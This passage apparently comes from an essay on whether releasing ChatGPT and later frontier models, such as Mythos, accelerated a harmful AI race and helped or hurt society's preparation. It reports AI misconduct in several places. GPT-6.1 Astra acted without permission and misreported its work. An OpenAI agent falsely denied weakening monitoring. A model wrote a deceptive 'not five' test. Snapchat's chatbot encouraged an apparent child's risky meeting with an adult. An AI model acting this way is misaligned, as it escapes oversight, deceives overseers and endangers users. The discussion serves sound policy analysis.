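Two more results from 2026 bear on Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate. The first is an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was designed to resist future quantum computers and was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. In July, Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs.

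Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving it cuts the work of an attack by much more than half. An attack that once took 2¹²⁸ steps would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery prevented harm without causing any.

The other result concerns PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, its developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Within days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation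 confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation by 26 October.

Together with the tests of Mythos, these cases show that language models can find serious flaws that experts have missed for years, which was still uncertain in 2024. However, honest researchers made both discoveries, and in the case of HAWK they used a model that the public could not download. Kapoor and colleagues were asking about criminals doing damage with published weights, and neither case is an example of that. There is now strong evidence that a sufficiently capable open model could add much harm of this kind, but the evidence that open models have already done so is still weak.

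The low estimate also assumed that defenders would have better access to the best tools. In 2026 they did have better access to Mythos, because Anthropic restricted it. If a company had published the weights of an equally capable model in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the people trying to repair thousands of flaws. Supporters of open weights who cite the 2024 estimate are therefore relying partly on other developers to restrict their models.

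### Whether "too dangerous" is marketing

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful the product is. Nolan reported that some analysts dismissed the limited release of Mythos for this reason. Others had earlier dismissed the caution over GPT-2 on the same grounds. The two cases are alike partly because Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

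Anthropic's timetable gives the suspicion some support. On 2 June the company wrote that it had not developed the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On 9 June it announced that its safeguards were robust enough. The last tests may have finished that week, but outsiders could not tell.

Still, a claim can be both good advertising and true. In 2019 OpenAI was predicting what people might do with GPT-2, and critics could fairly ask for evidence. In 2026 Anthropic could point to flaws that software maintainers had confirmed and repaired. For some flaws it could not yet reveal, it published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so people could later check that it had not written them after the fact. HAWK's designers had no interest in flattering Anthropic when they withdrew their own work. Willison (2026), an independent programmer,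 also sided with the company in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

### Who decides

If only some people should have a model, somebody has to choose them, as Anthropic did in April 2026. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that he was struck by "how reliant we are on the judgment of a handful of private actors". This worry applies even if Anthropic chose well, because its partners could repair their software before competitors that were not on the list could.

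Governments are accountable to voters, but the order of June 2026 weakened the case for leaving the choice to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order to the company took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The company had an interest in saying so, but if a government doesn't have to explain why it is shutting off a widely used product, it can also do so for bad reasons.

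*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested giving the choice to a third party, a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access to a model. Outside testers could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would deny them access next time. In April Anthropic also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects like its own. For now the company runs its own access programme, which has had three tiers since October.

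Choosing users carefully does not help if the fault lies in the model's own behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it had become worse in two respects, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The model pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and it was not always honest about what it had done, so it could have misled even trustworthy users.

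By November, many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release some of their internal models, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026). Keeping such models inside the company would protect the public from criminals who might misuse them, but it would also leave the most powerful systems with a few companies, where outsiders could not use or examine them. The signatories of Mozilla's statement had warned about that kind of concentration three years earlier.

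## Whether ChatGPT's release started a harmful race

Nobody could have used the ChatGPT of 2022 to find thousands of software flaws, so misuse is a weak reason for thinking that OpenAI should have kept it private. A better reason is its effect on OpenAI's rivals. Many people who thought ChatGPT itself was harmless believed that the release set off a competition that brought dangerous systems closer. Their argument has five steps:

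1. ChatGPT was an unexpected success.
2. Its success alarmed other companies.
3. Those companies hurried out products that they would otherwise have held back or tested for longer.
4. Investors put much more money into AI.
5. Models then improved faster, which left less time to learn how to make them safe.

The evidence is good for the early steps and gets weaker for the later ones. Even if all five happened, the release did harm only to the extent that they would not have happened without it.

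### A launch hurried by rivals

Race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move faster and check less because rivals might get ahead, affected OpenAI before they affected Google. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023) reproduces a column by Roose about how ChatGPT came about. According to the column, in mid-November 2022 OpenAI had nearly finished testing GPT-4 and planned to release it early in 2023, along with a few chatbots. Executives then told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks, using an older model. Some executives feared that a rival would launch first. They also hoped that user feedback would improve GPT-4.

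OpenAI's staff had low expectations for ChatGPT because Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped that year and Meta had withdrawn another language model, Galactica, after three days. Some OpenAI employees also thought that a chatbot based on a two-year-old model would bore people. ChatGPT quickly reached two million users, but Altman thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth and asked the company's president, Greg Brockman, to delete a post announcing the number.

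### Alarm at Google

Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's, so the company had to move more cautiously. Some outsiders suspected that Google was really protecting its search engine, according to Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*. Google may have had both motives, and either would have kept LaMDA private for longer.

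Google's management responded to ChatGPT within weeks by declaring a "code red" and speeding up many AI products. It also created a "green lane", a faster route through the company's internal reviews, according to *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 paper by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, which ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA and was at first open only to a small group of testers. Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. According to the website Neuron Makers, the timing was deliberate, and Bing was running GPT-4 weeks before OpenAI announced that model. Google's advertisement for Bard included a false answer about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told The Verge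 that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Snapchat soon added its own chatbot, warning users of its "many deficiencies" and apologising in advance.

Google opened Bard to the public in March. Later that year it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, which Fortune (2026) attributes to competitors such as ChatGPT. Sarah Myers West, managing director of a policy research group, called the competition toxic in the AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*. She worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they would behave.

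Google's change of course is the best evidence that ChatGPT's release made a competitor hurry. The evidence about Microsoft is less clear. Its chatbot had rattled testers months before its public launch, so the project must have been under way before ChatGPT appeared. *Supremacy*, a book by the journalist Parmy Olson, traces Nadella's enthusiasm to GitHub Copilot, an earlier tool that helps programmers write code. ChatGPT may have led Microsoft to release the new Bing sooner, but Microsoft would probably have built it anyway.

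Haste also did fairly little direct damage in 2023, mostly insults, wrong answers and a fall in one share price. The argument that ChatGPT's release started a harmful race depends more on lasting changes in how companies behave, such as greater secrecy. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it revealed little about how the model worked. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave both competition and safety as reasons, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other AI developers* (2023). Withholding a design may slow imitators, but it also makes the model harder for outside safety researchers to study.

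### Money and the speed of progress

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, dates the race to develop and make money from AI to ChatGPT's debut in November 2022. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, ten times what it had invested in 2019. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million. But the Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, that Microsoft and OpenAI were already in advanced talks about more investment. The release may have increased the sum.

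If the money and the competition sped up progress, one might expect the gaps between OpenAI's main models to have shrunk afterwards. They did, though only a little at first:

| Model | Announced | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-6 | By October 2026 | 14 at most |

This is weak evidence of a speed-up, because the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, long before ChatGPT, was also short. Companies also choose when a model deserves a new number, and OpenAI released many improved models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's measurements of software tasks are better evidence, and they suggest that the seven-month doubling time may have become shorter in 2024. A speed-up then would fit the argument, since it takes a year or more to turn investment into data centres and then into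 better models. It would also fit a technical explanation, because developers began to get large gains in 2024 from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Whether the release caused a one-time jump or a lasting increase in pace matters as much as the size of the speed-up. If it brought every later model forward by four months and changed nothing else, safety researchers would have lost four months, once. If it instead shortened the doubling time from seven months to five, AI would have gone through 9.6 doublings after four years. Those would have taken 67 months at the old rate, so progress would be 19 months ahead of the old pace and the gap would still be growing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

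### Whether someone else would have done it

The release of ChatGPT can explain only a little of the race by itself, because OpenAI had already planned to release a chatbot based on GPT-4 early in 2023. GPT-4 came out on 14 March, 104 days after ChatGPT. If OpenAI had kept to its original plan, the GPT-4 chatbot might well have alarmed Google more than ChatGPT did, because GPT-4 was a much better model. To prevent the race, OpenAI would have had to cancel its chatbots altogether, and then a rival might have launched one first.

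Several of OpenAI's rivals could have released a similar chatbot first. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that other laboratories had similar capabilities before ChatGPT (Crouse, 2025, *Google's Hassabis*). DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow, which it planned to release more widely in 2023. Anthropic finished training its first version of Claude in the summer of 2022.

But having a chatbot did not guarantee a craze. Meta had released BlenderBot to little effect, and OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in their own software. ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and pleasant to talk to. Another company might have found the same combination within months, or it might have released something duller or more tightly restricted. Google had strong reasons to wait if its rivals also waited. So it seems likely that a rival would have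 launched a chatbot in 2023 even without ChatGPT, but less certain that it would have had the same effect.

Anthropic had held Claude back partly to avoid feeding the excitement about AI, but its caution may have had the opposite effect. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot had spread inside OpenAI shortly before OpenAI's leaders ordered a launch within weeks. This fits Roose's account of executives who were afraid of being upstaged. The executives also wanted feedback from users, however, so Claude may not have been the main reason. A participant in one online discussion gave about a 30% chance that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

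If the rumours did matter, a company can contribute to a race just by building a model that competitors hear about. Keeping the model private still helps, because a rumour attracts far less money and attention than a product with 100 million users. OpenAI was also responsible for how it reacted to the rumours.

Some critics blamed ChatGPT's training method, RLHF, as well as its launch. Paul Christiano, who had helped to invent RLHF and led alignment research at OpenAI, responded in January 2023 with *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF had added little to the commercial value of language models until then, because companies could have done nearly as well by training models to imitate good answers. He expected that they would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He also argued that if such methods were left undeveloped, people would underestimate what their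 models could do, and progress would be slower at first and then more sudden once somebody discovered the unused ability.

Christiano was defending his own work, but the history of ChatGPT gives him some support. The first stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate human-written conversations, would probably have been enough to produce a usable chatbot. His argument defends RLHF better than it defends the launch, because a company could have developed the method without offering it to millions of people.

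Later estimates are rougher. In 2023 one critic of Anthropic guessed that the company's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mainly because its competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. Another participant in the discussion objected that releasing a product some months early does not bring the most dangerous systems forward by the same amount. The critic replied that the true figure was probably larger, because early products attract money and talent, and AI itself speeds up research.

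Both had a point. Much of the work on later models, such as building chip factories and power stations, does not start sooner just because a chatbot is released sooner. But ChatGPT gave investors a reason to pay for that work. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI's decision alone brought later models forward by a few months, though it could be well over a year if the launch permanently raised the rate of investment.

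The race began before ChatGPT. Elon Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they distrusted the people who were then ahead, and dissenters from OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Barrington Hills Observer's *The race to dominate A.I* (2023) notes that the men who claimed to be most worried about AI were among the most determined to build it. Each of their quarrels led to another laboratory and more competition.

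### Hassabis's regret

Demis Hassabis is an unusual critic of the race because he is one of its leaders. A few weeks before ChatGPT's launch made the race public, he warned against moving fast and compared some people in his field to experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material" (Perrigo, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

In October 2024, soon after winning a Nobel Prize, Hassabis said he would rather AI had stayed at "more of a scientific level" but that it had become too popular, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*. In August 2025 he told the *Guardian* that he would have left AI "in the lab for longer" and "maybe cured cancer or something like that", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster* (2025).

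He gave the fullest version in an April 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, transcribed in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. In his ideal world, the best scientists would work together as physicists do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would understand each step towards human-level AI before taking the next. He thought this might take a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, people would benefit from narrow systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which more than three million scientists now use. AlphaFold carries few of the dangers of a general system because it does one job.

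In early 2023 Hassabis told Axios that public chatbots were "pretty interesting and very useful", though still something like toys. He compared them to Michael Faraday's public demonstrations of electricity, which took place before anyone could foresee its uses. People who defend early release emphasize the benefits of chatbots more than he does.

His regret is convenient for Google, which had fallen behind, but he was calling for caution before that happened. DeepMind's plan to release Sparrow in 2023 shows that he was not proposing to keep every chatbot in the laboratory.

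His remark about cancer is harder to accept. Hassabis told Abram that a new drug takes about ten years on average to develop and that only about 10% of candidates pass clinical trials. Three or four more years of laboratory work would therefore have made little difference to patients by 2026. The chatbot boom has also paid for much of the computing power that scientific AI uses.

The larger problem is that Hassabis's alternative, a CERN for AI, required every leading laboratory to cooperate. OpenAI would not have brought that about by keeping ChatGPT to itself. When asked in 2023 about Google's rush to release its tools, Hassabis himself accepted the pressure, saying that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics". By June 2026 he was publicly worrying about a "race to the bottom" among laboratories and calling for regulation that could keep up with them, according to Stanford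 Graduate School of Business (2026).

### "Decoding Intentions"

A company that wants to avoid a race has to convince its rivals that it will hold back, but anyone can claim to be careful. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner suggested that companies and governments use costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions that will harm the sender if they break their word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of a government that mobilises troops in a crisis. This is expensive, so a government that was bluffing would be less likely to do it.

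The same logic applies to a product launch. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $50 million to a company, and delaying a model would cost it $80 million. A company that cared only about money would launch, because waiting would mean a net loss of $30 million. A company that waits anyway gives outsiders some evidence that it cares about safety.

The paper uses four kinds of costly signal, which come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, by the political scientist Kai Quek:

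- Tying hands means making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
- Sunk costs are paid at the start and cannot be recovered, like money spent on a testing centre.
- Instalment costs continue into the future, such as the cost of letting inspectors verify an AI system year after year.
- Reducible costs are paid at the start but may be recovered later. A company might invest in models that are easier to interpret and then find that customers prefer them.

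One of the paper's case studies compares OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published a system card, a long report on the model's risks and the company's attempts to reduce them. Researchers thought well of the report, but the paper argues that ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed this sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The launch had put pressure on other companies to speed up or bypass their own reviews. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner found this strikingly similar to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid, though they acknowledged that OpenAI had not meant the release to attract much attention.

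"Decoding Intentions" treated Anthropic's delay of Claude as an instalment cost, because the company gave up revenue it could not recover. The paper took the delay as evidence that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". However, the delay was clearly flawed as a signal, because few outsiders knew about Claude in 2022 and most of the credit came afterwards. A delay cannot reassure competitors who have heard only that a model exists.

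### The dispute on OpenAI's board

The paper caused trouble at OpenAI because Toner sat on its board. Altman called her to say that it "could cause problems" because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Toner offered to write the board an apology. The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) reports that Altman then tried to have her removed. He told other directors that another board member, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner out, according to people with knowledge of the calls. McCauley called this "absolutely false", and OpenAI said that Altman remembered the conversations very differently.

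The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but the paper was at most a small part of the reason. Toner later said that the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him when the paper came out (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). They had also clashed with him over vacant board seats and worried that he was not telling them everything about a project to make AI chips. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" that included problems with honesty (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She has denied that a frightening technical advance prompted the decision.

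Her evidence does show how little control the board had over ChatGPT's release. She told the jury that the directors learned about ChatGPT from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). OpenAI's management expected a minor research preview, which makes its failure to tell the board more understandable. But the board's job was to make sure that the company's AI benefited humanity, and nobody asked it whether releasing ChatGPT would do that.

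Competition also helped defeat the board. Within days of the dismissal, customers were considering rival products and Google was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers. Microsoft offered Altman his own laboratory, and more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they might follow him there. The directors let him return. Toner had told executives that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission", but its staff could have continued the same work at Microsoft. In 2024 she and McCauley concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

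### What one company can achieve alone

Economists often describe a race like this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all the companies slowed down, but each company does better by going faster, whatever the others do. A company that slows down alone in such a race only falls behind.

A 2026 model from the University of Chicago gives slightly more reason for hope. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one company convincingly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. For example, a company that expects its rival to launch in three months may skip six months of tests to launch first. If the rival credibly promises to wait nine months, the company can finish the tests and still launch first. The promise would help much less if the company were rushing for another reason, such as a shortage of money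 or a third competitor that had promised nothing.

Anthropic had made a promise of roughly this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which committed it not to train more powerful models until adequate safety measures were in place. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman also cited the lack of progress toward federal safety rules as a reason.

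Patell and Guest identify two weaknesses in costly signals that help explain the reversal. They are writing about governments, but the same problems affect companies. The gains from breaking a promise may grow until they exceed the damage to the sender's reputation, and the sender's intentions may change. Keeping the promise required little sacrifice in 2023, when Anthropic was a small company behind OpenAI, but much more in 2026, when it was competing for the lead.

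The revised policy still allows a delay, but only while Anthropic believes it has a "significant lead", according to FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount*. Even if every company adopted this rule, a pause would last only until the others had nearly caught up with the leader. Based on Anthropic's estimate of its lead with Mythos, that might take less than a year.

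Anthropic's defenders can reply that if the most careful laboratory stops, less careful ones will build the most powerful systems. Tegmark was unmoved, saying of the laboratories, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place" (Atlas Daily, *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*). He has a point about how the race began, but a company that helped start it cannot end it by leaving.

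Companies have nevertheless shown some restraint since then. Anthropic withheld Mythos only six weeks after weakening its policy, and OpenAI was soon planning a restricted release of its own. When OpenAI paused in August, Toner called it a positive sign and said that what matters is whether laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These decisions allowed months for particular tests and repairs, but longer delays would probably require an agreement. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone and asked the US government to help the laboratories slow down together, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

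## Whether early release helped society prepare

ChatGPT's release may have left the world with some months less to prepare for AI, but this matters only if people would have used that time. Defenders of the release doubt that they would have. They argue that few people prepare for a technology they have never tried, so an early release prompts them to start.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

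Altman argued for early release in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Last Week in AI dates to 24 February 2023, ten days after Roose's conversation with Sydney. He thought a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, would be safer than a sudden one. Weak systems would do limited damage when they failed, so developers could learn from them and avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Meanwhile, the public could try the technology and governments could write rules for it while the stakes were low. He added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without experience.

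OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, published on 5 April 2023, acknowledged that testing could not predict every way people would use or abuse a model. The company had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and expected to learn the rest from real use. It said that ChatGPT replies users had already flagged as wrong had helped make GPT-4 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, though this is the company's own figure.

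OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for instance because releases were "accelerating an unsafe race". It did not explain how anyone would recognise that moment. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared this commitment to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

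Alexander also pointed out that the argument for gradual release does not support fast release. A company that accepted this argument would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. Instead, GPT-4 was about to follow ChatGPT and the new Bing within four months, and he thought nobody had even partly adapted to the first two.

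Alexander then suggested better reasons for OpenAI to hurry. Safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so a careful company might build a lead now and use it later to pause when its systems become dangerous. Faster progress might also bring a frightening but limited accident sooner, leaving people five years to respond to it instead of five months. He doubted both plans. Rivals had matched OpenAI's models within months, so there was little lead to save, and the researchers he knew already had more than enough to study. The plans also required companies to become cautious when caution would hurt them most. Anthropic's retreat from its safety commitment in February 2026 supports that last doubt, although OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against it.

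### Aaronson's "Should GPT exist?"

Two days before Altman's statement, Aaronson published the best-known defence of release by someone partly independent of OpenAI. He was spending a year at the company, where his main project was a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would let software recognise text generated by its models.

He began by comparing the harm so far with that of nuclear weapons, which societies restrict because they kill millions. The worst effects of ChatGPT he could think of were cheating on term papers, emotional distress and "future shock". One reader of his blog replied that polluters make the same defence, because nobody can name the particular people their smoke has harmed. Teachers all over the world were redesigning assignments to prevent cheating, which is the kind of harm a death toll leaves out. This is a fair point, but it shows only that ChatGPT had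 drawbacks, and the reader admitted not knowing whether they outweighed the benefits.

Because Aaronson worried about crying wolf, he decided to reserve the phrase "dangerous alignment failure" for cases in which somebody was actually harmed, or got help with something like fraud or propaganda. Another reader objected that if AI became vastly more powerful all at once, the first person it harmed might die along with everyone else. The objection depends on a sudden leap, and so far AI has improved over years. Still, Aaronson's rule is too strict for a technology that might leap. A safety researcher can report a worrying fault before anyone gets hurt without demanding that the company withdraw the product. Aaronson mainly feared that such demands would discredit the field.

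He also doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. Governments do restrict some peaceful technologies that many people want, such as mind-altering drugs, but the War on Drugs required mass surveillance and imprisonment. A reader replied that no ban was necessary, because OpenAI could license its models to fewer people and the public could not train such large models itself. This was a good answer on 22 February 2023, but it became weaker about nine days later, when someone leaked LLaMA and people could get a large model without training one. The difficulty of a ban also works partly against Aaronson's side, since it means that a company can't easily undo a mistaken release.

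His favourite example was nuclear power. He argued that campaigners in the 1970s and 1980s were certain they were saving the world, but contributed to climate change by making reactors slow and expensive to build, which left the world dependent on fossil fuels. One reader objected that he was assuming a large expansion of nuclear power would have gone well. Another credited the early campaigners with some of the rules that made reactors safe.

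Alexander accepted the history but rejected the comparison. In Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, he imagined a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on a coin toss once a day, double or nothing, and guesses right 75% of the time. If he stakes everything on each of five tosses, he will have about $7,600 on average, but he has only a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of winning all five, and otherwise he loses everything. Under the Kelly criterion, he would stake the fraction 2 × 0.75 − 1, or half his money, on each toss so that he can recover from a loss.

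Alexander argues that nuclear power puts only part of the world at risk, since the world would survive another Chernobyl, while a technology that could kill everyone risks all of it. A civilisation that took ten such risks at even odds would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. This is a good reason to treat superhuman AI differently from reactors, but nobody thought the ChatGPT of 2022 could kill everyone. Alexander thought he and Aaronson did not really disagree, because he took Aaronson to be answering people who wanted bans over misinformation and rude chatbots.

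### The "Faust parameter"

Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02.

The second comment on the post said that nobody could reasonably put the risk from AI below 30%. That is 15 times the 2% risk Aaronson would accept, so if the comment was right, he should have wanted to stop by his own standard. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never offered 2% as an estimate of the risk. But he then estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or slightly higher chance that it would help save humanity. His estimate therefore equalled his limit and left no room for error. Carlsmith and Hubinger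 have both put the risk above 10%, and if they are right, it is more than five times what Aaronson would accept.

The test suits the decision to build superhuman AI better than the decision to release ChatGPT. If releasing a chatbot raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 10.5%, the release would add only half a percentage point, and the other ten would remain if OpenAI had kept it private. The reward would also be smaller, because one chatbot does not answer all of humanity's greatest questions. Some of the reward has since arrived. Aaronson hoped to learn, for example, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude helped to find less than four years later.

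### The consent objection

A 2% chance of human extinction is an expected loss of about 160 million lives, and almost none of the people at risk had any say in what OpenAI did. This lack of say was the main complaint in *The AI Dilemma*, a talk Harris and Raskin gave in early 2023. They run the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful product design. They cited a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. They said nobody would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing, yet a handful of companies were rushing all of humanity aboard.

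Harris and Raskin wanted companies to slow down public release, not stop research. They compared public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground, and wanted companies to show that a model was safe before releasing it, as drug makers do. They had tested Snapchat's new chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old girl who was about to go away with an adult she had met on the app. The chatbot encouraged her and gave her advice.

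The comparison with the plane exaggerates the danger of ChatGPT, since the researchers were estimating the risk from much more advanced systems. Adults could also decline to use ChatGPT. The Snapchat test is a stronger example, because children cannot give meaningful consent and the company had pinned the chatbot to the top of their friends lists.

Aaronson replied that nobody had given earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, cars or the internet. This is true, but it shows only that inventors have rarely asked permission. OpenAI accepted that everyone affected should have a significant say in how AI develops, and said that first-hand experience of its tools had helped people join the discussion more effectively. People probably need to try a technology before they can form a useful opinion of it, but OpenAI asked for their opinion after the launch, when it was too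 late for them to refuse the release.

The remedy that Harris and Raskin proposed could lead to the sudden transition that Altman wanted to avoid. If laboratories do research at full speed but release little, the gap between what they have and what the public knows about keeps growing until the eventual release.

### Whether lessons from weak systems carry over

Learning from weak systems is useful only if strong ones have similar faults. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test" for this reason. People who expected AI to advance in one big leap thought the release was harmful, and those who expected steady progress thought it was a chance to learn. The company expects steady progress but concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

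Aaronson defended the steady view in an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research. He expected the ability to deceive to develop gradually, like every other ability. When someone asked a GPT model to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, the model wrote a test called "not five" that actually checked whether the number was five. Aaronson compared this deception to a preschooler's, and expected researchers to study better deceivers as they appeared. He also welcomed the change in his own field, AI safety, where researchers had worked for decades without a mathematical theory or any data and now at least had data. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity would be doomed if AI went straight from harmless chatbots to systems that plotted in secret.

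The incidents of 2026 fit Aaronson's expectation fairly well. For example, OpenAI found out when one of its agents falsely denied having weakened the company's monitoring. But researchers can count only the lies they detect, so they would see clumsy deception even if some models had become good at deceiving them.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, use the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall to raise another difficulty. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk is a safety device, but it will only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse.

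The three philosophers argue that AI safety may work like the chalk. They assume that an AI system will eventually fail, meaning it will be directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They also assume that the failure will be worse if the system is more powerful when it happens, and that safety measures postpone it. If so, safety measures make the expected outcome worse. They present this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which assumption is false.

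The argument is less opposed to early release than it first appears, because a crude chatbot that fails in public does so while it is still weak. The bigger worry is a fix that hides a fault and lets development continue, as Microsoft's limit on Bing conversations did.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose the damage a failing system could do doubles every year, and a safeguard delays the first failure by three years. The failure will then do eight times as much damage. If the safeguard also has a 90% chance of preventing the failure altogether, the expected damage is 0.1 × 8, or 0.8 times what it would be without the safeguard, so the safeguard is worth having. If the chance of prevention is only 80%, the expected damage is 1.6 times what it would be without the safeguard, so the safeguard is not worth having.

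Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can be good enough, because fallible people have to design and enforce them and each further improvement is harder than the last. They consider the reply that people learn from failures, which is close to OpenAI's position, and answer that the same reasoning applies to the next system and every one after it. This seems to overlook the possibility that a government that has seen a serious AI accident may forbid the next system.

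### Deaths and lawsuits

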